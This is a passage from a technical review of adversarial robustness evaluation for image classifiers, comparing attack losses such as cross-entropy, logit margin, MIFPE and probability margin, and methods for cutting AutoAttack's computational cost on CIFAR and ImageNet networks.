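Tariolle and Yger tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 50 pictures each. Success rates were between 22% and 28% for SimBA and between 56% and 70% for Square Attack, with no statistically significant difference between untargeted runs, targets fixed early, and targets known from an earlier run. On the robust ResNet-50, most pictures were either misclassified within 100 steps or still classified correctly at the end. Only nine or ten fell in between, where a better direction could have saved queries. Each picture accounts for two percentage points of the success rate, so the test could easily have missed a gain of the size that multi-targeted attacks usually achieve on robust networks.

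## 2023 to 2025: whether saturation explains the failures on robust models

On most robust networks, a cross-entropy attack leaves accuracy a few percentage points higher than stronger attacks do. One possible cause is saturation, the shrinking of the cross-entropy gradient as the network becomes certain of the true class. But adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, especially on attacked images, so they should rarely saturate. Another possible explanation is that some changes to an image increase cross-entropy without leading to a misclassification. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers proposed three losses that are relevant to this question. They cited saturation or rounding to justify two of them. The third saturates in the same way as cross-entropy but still beats it on robust networks.

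### How confident a network has to be

In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed value of $1-p_y$ is off by up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. If the true class has a probability of 0.99, the relative error is at most about six parts in a million. It can reach 1% only when the probability is above about 0.999994, which requires a logit lead of about 12 over a single competitor.

Attack results indirectly suggest how often robust networks are this confident. Xie and colleagues tested a leading CIFAR-10 network with 93.27% clean accuracy. Cross-entropy PGD lowered its accuracy to 73.98% and AutoAttack to 71.10%, so cross-entropy alone achieved 87% of AutoAttack's reduction. The cross-entropy gradient must have been usable on most of the images that an attack could make the network misclassify. It may still have vanished on some of the rest, possibly those the network is most confident about.

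Jin and Rinard's network is better evidence against saturation as a general explanation of the failures. Its logits were all close to zero, so it could not have been saturated, yet rescaling them made Schwinn and colleagues' cross-entropy attack far stronger.

Saturation does limit some attacks on undefended networks. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied targeted attacks in which images are altered using an ordinary ResNet-50 and then tested on other networks. These attacks have to continue well past the decision boundary to transfer. Under cross-entropy, the target's logit margin stopped growing at around 10 because its probability was already nearly 1. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 let the margin keep growing. An evaluator attacking a robust network only needs to reach the boundary, where no class has a probability near 1.

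### What an attacker should maximise

Even without saturation, cross-entropy can be higher on an image the network classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies. Even a search that always finds the highest cross-entropy may therefore miss an adversarial example.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate this for any number of classes $K$. They compare two sets of probabilities, with the true class first and $\epsilon$ standing for a small number, not the budget:

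$$A = \left(\tfrac{1}{K}+\epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K}-\epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K},\; \ldots,\; \tfrac{1}{K}\right), \qquad B = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon,\; 0,\; \ldots,\; 0\right)$$

The network is right under $A$ and wrong under $B$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the cross-entropy approaches $\log K$ for $A$ and $\log 2$, about 0.69, for $B$. The limit for $A$ grows without bound as classes are added. With 1,000 classes it is about 6.9, ten times the limit for $B$. The example assumes that the attacker can produce both outputs within the budget, so it shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common.

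Their general argument is about bounds. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is never below the 0-1 loss, because a misclassified picture has a true-class probability of at most one half. A defender who makes this upper bound small also makes the error small. An attacker who makes it large has no such guarantee, since the bound can rise while the error stays at zero. Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the best margin over all wrong classes:

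$$\max_{t \neq y} \; \max_{\delta} \; \left( z_t(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) \right)$$

If this maximum is positive, the change that produces it causes a misclassification, and if it is negative, no permitted change does. Robey and colleagues point out that their result holds for any classifier, whereas Gowal and colleagues' theorem on multi-targeted attacks covers only linear ones. But Gowal and colleagues' theorem also guarantees that $K-1$ gradient searches reach the maximum. Robey and colleagues' result only identifies the right quantity to maximise, and a gradient search on a deep network may still miss the maximum. Their result also gives no reason to prefer separate targeted runs to an untargeted margin run, because both have the same maximum.

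Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), optimises a separate change to the input for each wrong class and returns the one with the largest margin. Each run maximises the same logit difference as MultiTargeted. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with 30 steps per class, using the RMSprop optimiser, left accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, in about a fifth of the time. Targeted Auto-PGD with the same number of steps matched BETA on one network and was stronger on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points.

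These results confirm that targeted runs find nearly everything AutoAttack finds, but they don't isolate the effect of the loss. The closest comparison with cross-entropy uses smaller networks. On one trained with PGD, a 40-step cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 45.91%, while BETA with 10 steps per class reduced it to 43.64%. BETA used a different loss, fixed targets and 90 steps in total, so any of the three could explain the difference.

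Robey and colleagues also trained networks on pictures generated by BETA. In standard adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls as training continues, an effect called robust overfitting. Under Auto-PGD, the robust accuracy of a network trained on PGD pictures fell from 44.36% at its best to 42.62% at the end of training, while that of a network trained on BETA pictures fell from 44.32% to 44.12%. The better attack objective therefore made training more stable but did not make the best network more robust, and each BETA picture took about nine times as many gradient steps to produce.

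### How the scale of the logits weights the wrong classes

The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of directions, one for each wrong class, weighted by probability. Multiplying every logit by a constant $c$ leaves the network's answers alone but changes the weights. For two wrong classes $i$ and $j$, the ratio of their weights becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{(c)}}{p_j^{(c)}} = e^{c(z_i - z_j)}$$

where $p_i^{(c)}$ is the probability after scaling. A large $c$ gives nearly all the weight to the leading wrong class, so the gradient points the same way as that of the logit margin. As $c$ approaches zero, every wrong class gets the same weight. The table shows this for a four-class network with logits (1, 0.6, 0.3, 0), where the first class is the true one.

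| Logits multiplied by | Second class's share | Third class's share | Fourth class's share | Total weight, $1-p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 59% | 28% | 13% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.019 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |

At a factor of 10, the gradient already points almost entirely toward the second class, but the total weight is still far too large for rounding to matter. Rounding is a problem only in the last row. Rescaling can therefore strengthen a cross-entropy attack by changing its direction, even on a network whose gradients had no numerical problems.

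An example from Robey and colleagues' appendix shows how little rescaling this can take. A linear classifier with inputs $u$ and $v$ has the logits $(-v, -u, u)$, and the true class is again the first. The attack starts at $(0, -1)$ and can move up to 0.8 in any direction. Cross-entropy is highest straight up, at $(0, -0.2)$, where the logits are $(0.2, 0, 0)$ and the classification is still correct. Moving diagonally gives the logits $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$ and causes a misclassification, but the cross-entropy there is only 0.92, compared with 0.97 straight up. If the logits are multiplied by any factor above about 1.35, however, the point with the highest cross-entropy is misclassified. The larger logits also make the classifier more confident at the start, which should weaken the attack according to the saturation argument.

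Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, rescaled the logits of a TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that the strength of PGD changed markedly. They attributed this to vanishing gradients. Vanishing gradients can explain the change at large factors, but small factors make the network less confident, so any change at those factors must have another cause, such as the more even weighting of classes.

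Their alternative, SI-PGD, removes the scale from the loss. A typical network computes each logit by comparing the picture's internal features with a list of weights for that class. The result depends on the length of the two lists and on the angle $\theta_i$ between them. SI-PGD keeps only the angle and applies cross-entropy to

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{e^{s \cos\theta_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s \cos\theta_j}}$$

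A cosine is between $-1$ and 1, so with ten classes and $s = 1$, the true class's probability can't exceed 0.45 and the gradient's total weight can't fall below 0.55. Xu and colleagues prove that saturation is impossible in this case, but then introduce the multiplier $s$ to improve numerical stability. The proof doesn't cover large values of $s$. Setting $s = 9$ allows a gap of 18, which is enough for $p_y$ to round to 1. The multiplier also affects how strongly the attack favours the leading wrong class, as $c$ does in the table.

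They report that SI-PGD outperforms existing attacks on several defences. However, the class with the smallest angle isn't always the class the network predicts, because vector lengths and the bias added to each logit also affect the decision. SI-PGD can therefore raise its loss without moving the image closer to misclassification. Robey and colleagues found the same kind of fault in cross-entropy.

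### Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors*, also keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits afresh at every step. Their loss, MIFPE (minimise the impact of floating-point errors), is

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}} = \mathrm{CE}\left( \frac{T z}{\Delta}, \; y \right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}, \qquad T = 1$$

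Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest logits. The attack treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Dividing the logits by $\Delta$ puts the top two exactly 1 apart, so the true class's probability can't exceed 0.73 and the gradient can't vanish through saturation. Weng and colleagues used the same division in one version of their transfer attack.

Yu and Xu call floating-point error a fundamental reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness. In their conference slides, they acknowledge that underflow, where the whole gradient becomes zero, can't explain every failure, because many images have a gap too small to cause underflow. They attribute the other failures to rounding errors that are large relative to the gradient.

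An example in the 2025 follow-up by Yu and colleagues can test this account. Its ten logits range from $-2.1$ to 3.8. The true class has the highest logit, but the runner-up is close behind at 3.6, so the true class has a probability of only 0.43. The table compares plain cross-entropy with MIFPE on these logits, using the paper's error bound and assuming that the logit-margin gradient has length 1.

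| | Cross-entropy | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to the logits | 1 | 5 |
| Bound on the relative rounding error | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Leading wrong class's share of the weight | 62% | 99.6% |

MIFPE halves a numerical error that was already negligible, but it substantially changes the search direction. Its advantage over cross-entropy on unconfident networks is therefore more likely to come from how it weights the classes than from numerical precision.

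The weighting also changes during a run. When the true class is well ahead, dividing by the gap $\Delta$ shrinks the logits, so several wrong classes influence the search. As the gap closes, $1/\Delta$ grows and the gradient shifts towards the leading wrong class alone. MIFPE therefore behaves like the logit margin near the decision boundary. Antoniou and colleagues had obtained a similar progression by starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the margin loss.

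Yu and colleagues' results on 15 CIFAR-10 networks fit this interpretation. With 100 steps, MIFPE left accuracy on 14 of them 0.4 to 3.2 points lower than cross-entropy did, and 0.4 to 2.2 points lower than the logit margin loss did. The margin loss doesn't use the softmax, so it avoids the softmax's rounding errors. If precision were the whole explanation, MIFPE should have done no better than the margin loss. On the remaining network, which uses neural level sets, large logits had disabled cross-entropy, and fixing the rounding was enough to bring MIFPE within 0.1 points of the margin loss.

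Repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would directly test whether saturation explains the failures. It would raise the logit gap at which $p_y$ rounds to 1 from about 17 to about 37 without changing the weights of the classes. Yu and colleagues plot error bounds for different precisions, but their main table compares different losses.

They also replaced the fixed $T = 1$ with $t^*$, which is recomputed at every step to minimise the bound on the rounding error. Their formula for $t^*$ contains sums that depend on $t$, so the attacker has to solve it numerically. With one competing class, the solution is about 1.28, and $T = 1$ already gives a gradient coefficient within 4% of the maximum. The new version, T-MIFPE, lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.05 points more than MIFPE on the CIFAR-10 networks and was slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks.

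Two of the paper's broader claims don't match its table. The first is that both versions beat cross-entropy on every network, but on the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues they left one or two more images in 10,000 correctly classified than cross-entropy did. The second is that T-MIFPE beats GAMA everywhere, but GAMA was stronger on four of the five networks with more than ten classes.

### A margin between probabilities

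Xie and colleagues went back to a margin between softmax probabilities. Let $m$ be the wrong class with the highest probability. Their probability margin loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_m - p_y$$

Its gradient follows from the rule $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y \, \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_m \, \nabla_x(\log p_m)$$

The first gradient on the right comes from untargeted cross-entropy, and following it lowers the true class's probability. The second comes from targeted cross-entropy, and following it raises the leading wrong class's probability. The logit margin equals $\log p_m - \log p_y$, so its gradient is the sum of these two gradients with equal weights.

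Writing the result in terms of logits shows how the loss treats the other classes. Before a misclassification, the weight on class $m$ is $p_m(1 + p_y - p_m)$, and the weight on any other wrong class $i$ is $p_i(p_y - p_m)$. Compared with cross-entropy, the loss therefore multiplies the leading class's weight relative to the others by

$$1 + \frac{1}{p_y - p_m}$$

This factor is 3 when the true class leads by 0.5, and 11 when it leads by 0.1. At the boundary, the other classes no longer contribute, and the direction is the same as for the logit margin. Like MIFPE, the loss depends on several classes early in the attack and increasingly on one as the attack nears the boundary.

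The probability margin also saturates. Its weights add up to $p_y(1 - p_y + p_m)$, which is never more than $2(1-p_y)$, so they shrink towards zero at the same rate as those of cross-entropy. Its success on robust networks therefore can't come from avoiding saturation. It should fail where saturation is severe, and GAMA, which also uses a probability margin, did fail on the neural level sets network, where Yu and colleagues measured 79.69% accuracy under it, slightly higher than under cross-entropy.

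This is consistent with the poor results Carlini and Wagner got in 2016 with their objective $f_2$, which is nearly the same function. They were attacking a confident, undefended network and had to balance the loss against the size of the perturbation. PGD does not require that balance, and most robust networks are not confident enough for the gradient to vanish.

### How the losses compare on robust networks

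Xie and colleagues compared the losses on 29 leading robust networks, using 100 steps of PGD. The probability margin produced lower accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29. Compared with the best of those three, it lowered accuracy by a further 0.25 points or so on average on CIFAR-10, about 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and about 1.3 on ImageNet. The main comparison omits rescaled cross-entropy, which is in effect what MIFPE is, but a later table in the paper includes it. The next table here combines both sets of results.

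| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin | Rescaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RWRN-70-16 | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% | 71.25% |
| CIFAR-10, Mixing | 74.96% | 69.55% | 69.52% | 69.49% | 68.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 (Wang) | 48.19% | 43.93% | 43.90% | 43.66% | 43.03% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47% | 59.80% | 59.31% | 57.97% | 57.58% |
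| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.42% | 59.17% | 58.63% | 57.24% | 56.69% |
| ImageNet, Mixing | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% | 62.53% |

Rescaled cross-entropy was stronger than the probability margin by 0.3 to 0.8 points on 28 of the 29 networks. An evaluator who read only the main comparison would choose the second-best loss for a single PGD run. Switching between losses during the run, as Antoniou and colleagues proposed, also beat the probability margin on those 28 networks.

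Saturation does not easily explain the ImageNet results. Plain cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on eight of the 11 networks and stronger than the logit margin on three, so avoiding the softmax gave no consistent advantage. The two losses that start with several classes and end with one did better than both. With 999 wrong classes, the one with the highest score at the start is presumably less likely to be the easiest to reach.

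A small test by Xie and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They multiplied $p_m$ in the loss by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. On three ImageNet networks, reducing the factor from 1 to 0.75, which gives untargeted cross-entropy more influence, lowered accuracy by a further 0.10 to 0.13 points. Raising it to 1.5 left accuracy 0.38 to 0.44 points higher.

The exception among the 29 was the ImageNet "Mixing" network, which combines the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one. Rescaled cross-entropy left its accuracy 3.33 points higher than the probability margin did. Dividing by a large gap may spread the search over too many classes. If the true class leads the runner-up by 10 and each of the other 998 classes by 20, plain cross-entropy gives the runner-up 96% of the wrong-class weight. After division by 10, the leads are 1 and 2, and the runner-up's share is 0.3%. This would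 explain why the loss works on unconfident networks but fails on a confident one with many classes, though Xie and colleagues didn't measure the gaps. Plain cross-entropy did even worse on this network, leaving accuracy at 67.55%, so it probably has another problem too.

Rescaling can also conflict with Auto-PGD, which uses the loss value to determine when to halve its step size. Because the scale changes at every step, MIFPE's value can fall as the attack improves. If a three-class network's logits go from (3, 1, 0.9) to (1.1, 1, 0.5), the true class's lead shrinks from 2 to 0.1, but MIFPE falls from 0.54 to 0.32. This may be why rescaled cross-entropy was weaker with Auto-PGD than with ordinary PGD on all ten CIFAR-10 networks, by 1.47 points on the CIFAR-10 Mixing network and up to 0.51 on the others. On ImageNet, the two methods gave nearly equal results.

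### The full probability margin attack

Xie and colleagues' complete attack, PMA, uses the probability margin in the two-stage procedure of Margin Decomposition. The first 25 of its 100 steps use only one part of the loss, either $p_m$ or $-p_y$, and the rest use both. The gradient of $-p_y$ is $p_y$ times the cross-entropy gradient, so signed steps on the two losses are the same. A run that starts with $-p_y$ is therefore a cross-entropy attack that switches to a margin, much like the attack of Antoniou and colleagues.

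On all 29 networks, PMA produced the lowest accuracy of any untargeted attack tested, though on CIFAR-10 the loss itself contributed little to this result. On the first network in the table, plain PGD with the probability margin left accuracy at 71.76%, Margin Decomposition with the logit margin left it at 71.14%, and PMA left it at 71.10%. PMA's average lead over Margin Decomposition was 0.12 points across the ten CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, its average lead was 0.27 points and its largest was 0.55.

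Xie and colleagues slightly overstate some of PMA's gains. They report that it beat the best competing attack by up to 0.22 points, but the largest difference in their table is 0.19. They also write that it surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but in the table it left accuracy 0.03 points lower on two and tied on a third. On the CIFAR-10 Mixing network, PMA left accuracy 0.37 points higher than AutoAttack did. Still, a single 100-step PMA run came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network and, by their measurement, took about 3% of the time.

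They then attacked five ImageNet networks on a million captioned pictures from the web. These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeded if it changed the network's original prediction. By this measure, robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19%. This drop is weak evidence about robustness on recognisable objects, because many of the web pictures probably show nothing that fits an ImageNet class, and the original prediction may have been little more than a guess and easy to change. But the choice of loss mattered more on these pictures, with PMA leaving robustness 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than cross-entropy PGD did.

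Xie and colleagues also added a second attack to PMA on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Adding cross-entropy PGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points. Adding Auto-PGD with nine fixed targets lowered it by 0.05 to 0.52 points, more than any other addition. Targeted runs with DLR, the logit margin and the probability margin gave results within 0.06 points of each other on every network. PMA had already broken most of the pictures that these runs could break, so the choice of targeted loss could make little difference. But fixed targets still succeeded on some pictures where a better untargeted loss had failed, which gives some evidence about what an untargeted run misses. PMA combined with the targeted runs left accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks, and took about a quarter of the time.

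## 2022 to 2026: what to keep when evaluation time is limited

AutoAttack takes about 115 hours on a single Nvidia V100 GPU to test the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench and 177 hours for the runner-up, according to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Each extra target class, loss or restart adds another full run.

Stopping at the first success saves little computation on a robust network, because an image that survives the attack goes through every run to the last step. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 6,683 forward and backward passes per image on a network that kept 67.8% accuracy under attack. Each surviving image takes 9,727 passes, so these images accounted for about 99% of the total.

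### AutoAttack with parts removed

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks in their usual order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tested three robust networks from RobustBench and one defended by k-winners-take-all, which obscures the network's gradients. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 and cumulative running time after each attack.

| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners-take-all |
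|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4% (73 s) | 61.2% (19 s) | 60.0% (214 s) | 34.4% (21 s) |
| + targeted DLR | 67.8% (556 s) | 58.6% (140 s) | 58.1% (1,392 s) | 23.3% (197 s) |
| + targeted FAB | 67.8% (1,257 s) | 58.6% (307 s) | 58.0% (3,109 s) | 23.3% (362 s) |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% (2,452 s) | 58.6% (545 s) | 58.0% (6,041 s) | 13.7% (693 s) |

On the three robust networks, FAB and Square Attack together took about three quarters of the time and broke only one additional image. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, they broke no additional images. But on k-winners-take-all, leaving out Square Attack would have raised the measured accuracy by almost ten points. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the two Auto-PGD attacks for ordinary robust networks and the full ensemble for defences that may mask gradients. Even the full ensemble overestimates the robustness of k-winners-take-all,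 which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

The ablation removed whole attacks but kept all nine targets, so it can't show how many targets are needed to evaluate a robust network. It also measured only what each attack adds to the earlier ones. Pan and colleagues ran the attacks separately on two WideResNet-28-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images. Targeted Auto-PGD alone came within five images of the full ensemble on both networks, with about a fifth of the passes.

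The cross-entropy run is nearly redundant too. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) tested targeted Auto-PGD with and without it on eight networks. Including it lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points and took 3% to 12% more time.

Some researchers save time by cutting the wrong part of the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB from AutoAttack and uses fewer steps, but keeps Square Attack, which accounts for about half of all the passes. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. A weaker attack can also put networks in the wrong order, as the 2019 comparisons showed, although the paper argues that its comparisons remain fair because every network faced the same attack.

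### Changing the loss after the first step

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to get the strength of nine targeted runs from one untargeted run. Auto-PGD computes a gradient at the starting point before its main loop begins, and they used a different loss there:

- Variant A uses cross-entropy at the start and untargeted DLR in the main loop.
- Variant B uses DLR at the start and cross-entropy in the main loop.
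- Variant A+ is variant A with a few extra steps before the DLR steps. These maximise the negative of the targeted DLR loss, with the class currently ranked tenth as the target.

The extra steps in A+ weaken the true class, even though they push the picture away from a wrong one, because of the flaw in targeted DLR for low-ranked targets. With the logits (6, 4, 2, 1) from the earlier example and the last class as the target, the negative loss is $5/4.5 = 1.11$. Lowering the true-class logit to 5 raises it to $4/3.5 = 1.14$, and raising the third logit to 3 raises it to $5/4 = 1.25$. The steps therefore lower the true class and raise the classes ranked third and fourth, which an ordinary DLR run neglects. This may be why they help, although Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe them only as a way to stabilise the search.

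The next table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 after one run of 100 steps, or one such run per target. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | A | A+ | B | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 69.55% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 72.88% | 70.73% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 67.51% | 64.02% |
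| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 43.01% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 47.19% | 42.70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 36.45% | 31.28% |

Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on every network except the SVHN one, in a fifth to a seventh of the time. The order of the losses matters, as Antoniou and colleagues had found with longer stages.

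The gain from variant A is surprisingly large for a change that seems to affect only the first step. Auto-PGD's record of the best loss so far may explain it. Cross-entropy is never negative, while DLR is never positive before a misclassification. If the code keeps the starting cross-entropy value as the record, no later point can exceed it until the attack succeeds, and the search returns to its starting point whenever it halves the step size. Variant A would then act partly like a series of short restarts. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't discuss this, but a run that resets the record after the first step would show whether this is the cause.

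### Reusing directions and dropping hard pictures

Adaptive Auto Attack saves time by using information from earlier successful attacks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) builds on ODI, which begins each run by pushing the logits in a random direction. Liu, Cheng and colleagues recorded the directions that led to successful attacks on 11 defended networks and found a different bias on each. Their attack uses that bias.

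1. Run ODI once on every picture, with 25 attack steps, and record the class weights behind each success.
2. In later restarts, draw the true class's weight mostly from the side of zero that succeeded before. Give one other class, picked at random, a weight of 0.8 with its successful sign, and draw the rest at random.
3. Before each restart, rank the pictures by logit margin and drop those with the lowest margins. The share dropped grows by ten percentage points per restart up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%.
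4. Give the remaining pictures five more steps at each restart, up to 50.

On 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, this attack left accuracy about 0.1 points lower on average than AutoAttack did, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. On three defences with awkward loss surfaces, including feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, it used only about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

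Another experiment separates the ingredients. Every attack in the next table had 500 steps per picture and used a margin loss.

| Attack | RLPE | Self-adaptive training | OAAT | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restarts | 60.65% | 54.29% | 51.50% | 52.98% |
| Three target classes | 60.51% | 54.08% | 51.59% | 50.92% |
| Random ODI directions | 59.74% | 53.49% | 51.13% | 38.56% |
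| Reused directions | 59.61% | 53.37% | 51.08% | 38.08% |
| Reused directions, hard pictures dropped | 59.51% | 53.23% | 51.04% | 36.72% |
| The same with three target classes | 59.71% | 53.34% | 51.18% | 36.74% |

Most of the gain comes from ODI's varied starting points. Reusing good directions and dropping hard images each add about a tenth of a point on the first three defences and more on feature scattering. Using three target classes barely improves on ordinary restarts and makes the full method slightly weaker.

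Dropping pictures is risky because each dropped picture counts as robust, and a picture can have a low logit margin only because the search has been moving toward the wrong class. Liu, Cheng and colleagues limit the risk by dropping pictures gradually, but they drop the first tenth after a single run.

### Stepping outside the budget

The constraint-relaxation attack of Pan and colleagues lets the search temporarily leave the permitted region. It builds on MultiTargeted and chooses its target classes using an image it has already attacked.

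1. Run PGD on the picture and rank the wrong classes by their probabilities on the result.
2. Take the top $\log C$ classes, where $C$ is the number of classes. For each one, go back to the original picture and run up to 150 steps on a margin loss between that class and the true one.
3. Start with a step size of $\epsilon/2$ and halve it every 30 steps.
4. For the first ten of each 30 steps, widen the limit from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ plus the step size. After 20 steps, tighten it once to $\epsilon$ minus the step size, to shake the search loose.
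5. At every step, clip a copy of the picture to the real budget and stop if the network misclassifies that copy.

With a budget of 8/255, the search may therefore move a pixel value by up to 12/255 in its first ten steps, and by up to 10/255 in the ten steps after the first halving. The adversarial example it returns always stays within the 8/255 limit. Pan and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. Base 2 would give three targets for 10 classes, six for 100 and nine for 1,000, while the natural logarithm would give two, four and six.

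The attack left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench networks: 54 of 60 on CIFAR-10, 28 of 30 on CIFAR-100 and 13 of 15 on ImageNet. On average, it used 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The accuracy differences are mostly around a tenth of a percentage point. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, for example, the attack left 73.59% accuracy and AutoAttack left 73.71%.

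These extra successes don't seem to be luck. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time.

The relaxation explains the higher success rate but not the speed. Removing it raised accuracy under attack on six leading networks by 0.12 to 0.27 points, to within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's figures. So even without the relaxation, a short targeted attack that drops hard images was about as strong as AutoAttack on these networks.

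Part of the speedup comes from the comparison with AutoAttack, which includes 5,000 forward passes of Square Attack. Compared with targeted Auto-PGD alone on one of the WideResNet-28-10 networks, the reduction was about sixfold in forward passes and tenfold in backward passes.

The rest must come mainly from abandoning images early, perhaps earlier than the published settings imply. Pan and colleagues used five restarts and, from the second one on, attacked only the images whose margin loss had come within 0.05 of success. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, about 74% of images survive the attack, so running all 150 steps just once on each of them would bring the average across all images to at least 110 backward passes, but the reported average is 65. An evaluator who follows the written description should expect a smaller saving than reported.

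*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares low-compute forms of adversarial training, uses the method as a supplement to AutoAttack.

### Spending 1,000 gradient steps

Suppose an evaluator has time for 1,000 gradient steps per picture. These take 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, about a fifth of what AutoAttack uses on a picture that withstands all its attacks. At 100 steps per run, the evaluator could run ten untargeted restarts, attack each of ten target classes once, or try two losses on each of five targets. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the second option leaves one run for an untargeted attack. AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks, which Melis and colleagues recommend keeping, together use exactly 1,000 steps.

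If the only reachable class ranks seventh on the clean image, the ten-target plan includes it once and the five-target plan omits it. The restarts move toward it only if a starting point happens to favour it. The five-target plan has the advantage if the most likely class is reachable but difficult to reach with one particular loss.

An ensemble builder can make such choices automatically. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, start with an empty ensemble $A$ and repeatedly add the attack $a$ and number of steps $t$ that maximise

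$$\frac{Q(A \text{ with } a \text{ run for } t \text{ steps}) - Q(A)}{t}$$

where $Q$ is the share of pictures the ensemble breaks. They prove that the result breaks at least 63% as many pictures as the best ensemble of the same total length. This guarantee is too loose to separate the three plans, since it would allow 25% where the best ensemble breaks 40%. In practice, ensembles that they built on one CIFAR-10 network per norm matched or beat the existing ensembles on 44 of 45 other defences.

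*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the rule gave 8,700 of the 12,000 passes per image to restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. Under $\ell_2$, it gave 4,700 to targeted runs. This is weak evidence for restarts in a fixed-budget test, because the rule optimised results over a range of budgets and had to spend passes on a run at the most likely class, which largely repeats an untargeted run, before it could try the next. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the ensemble was on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack on 13 new networks, although AutoAttack never used more than 6,691 passes on them.

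For 10 classes, the evidence supports keeping nine targets and one good untargeted run. In compute-matched tests, Gowal and colleagues found that using more targets worked better than using more restarts on every CIFAR-10 network they tried. More recently, Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that five restarts of untargeted DLR left a CIFAR-10 network with 66.85% accuracy, against 65.82% for nine targets. The untargeted variant A+ reached 65.89% with five restarts, so better untargeted runs remove most of the difference. A second targeted loss looks like the worst use of the steps, since DLR broke only two images that Gao and colleagues' plain logit difference had missed. The untargeted run could use the probability margin attack, which Xie and colleagues found worked best when combined with targeted Auto-PGD.

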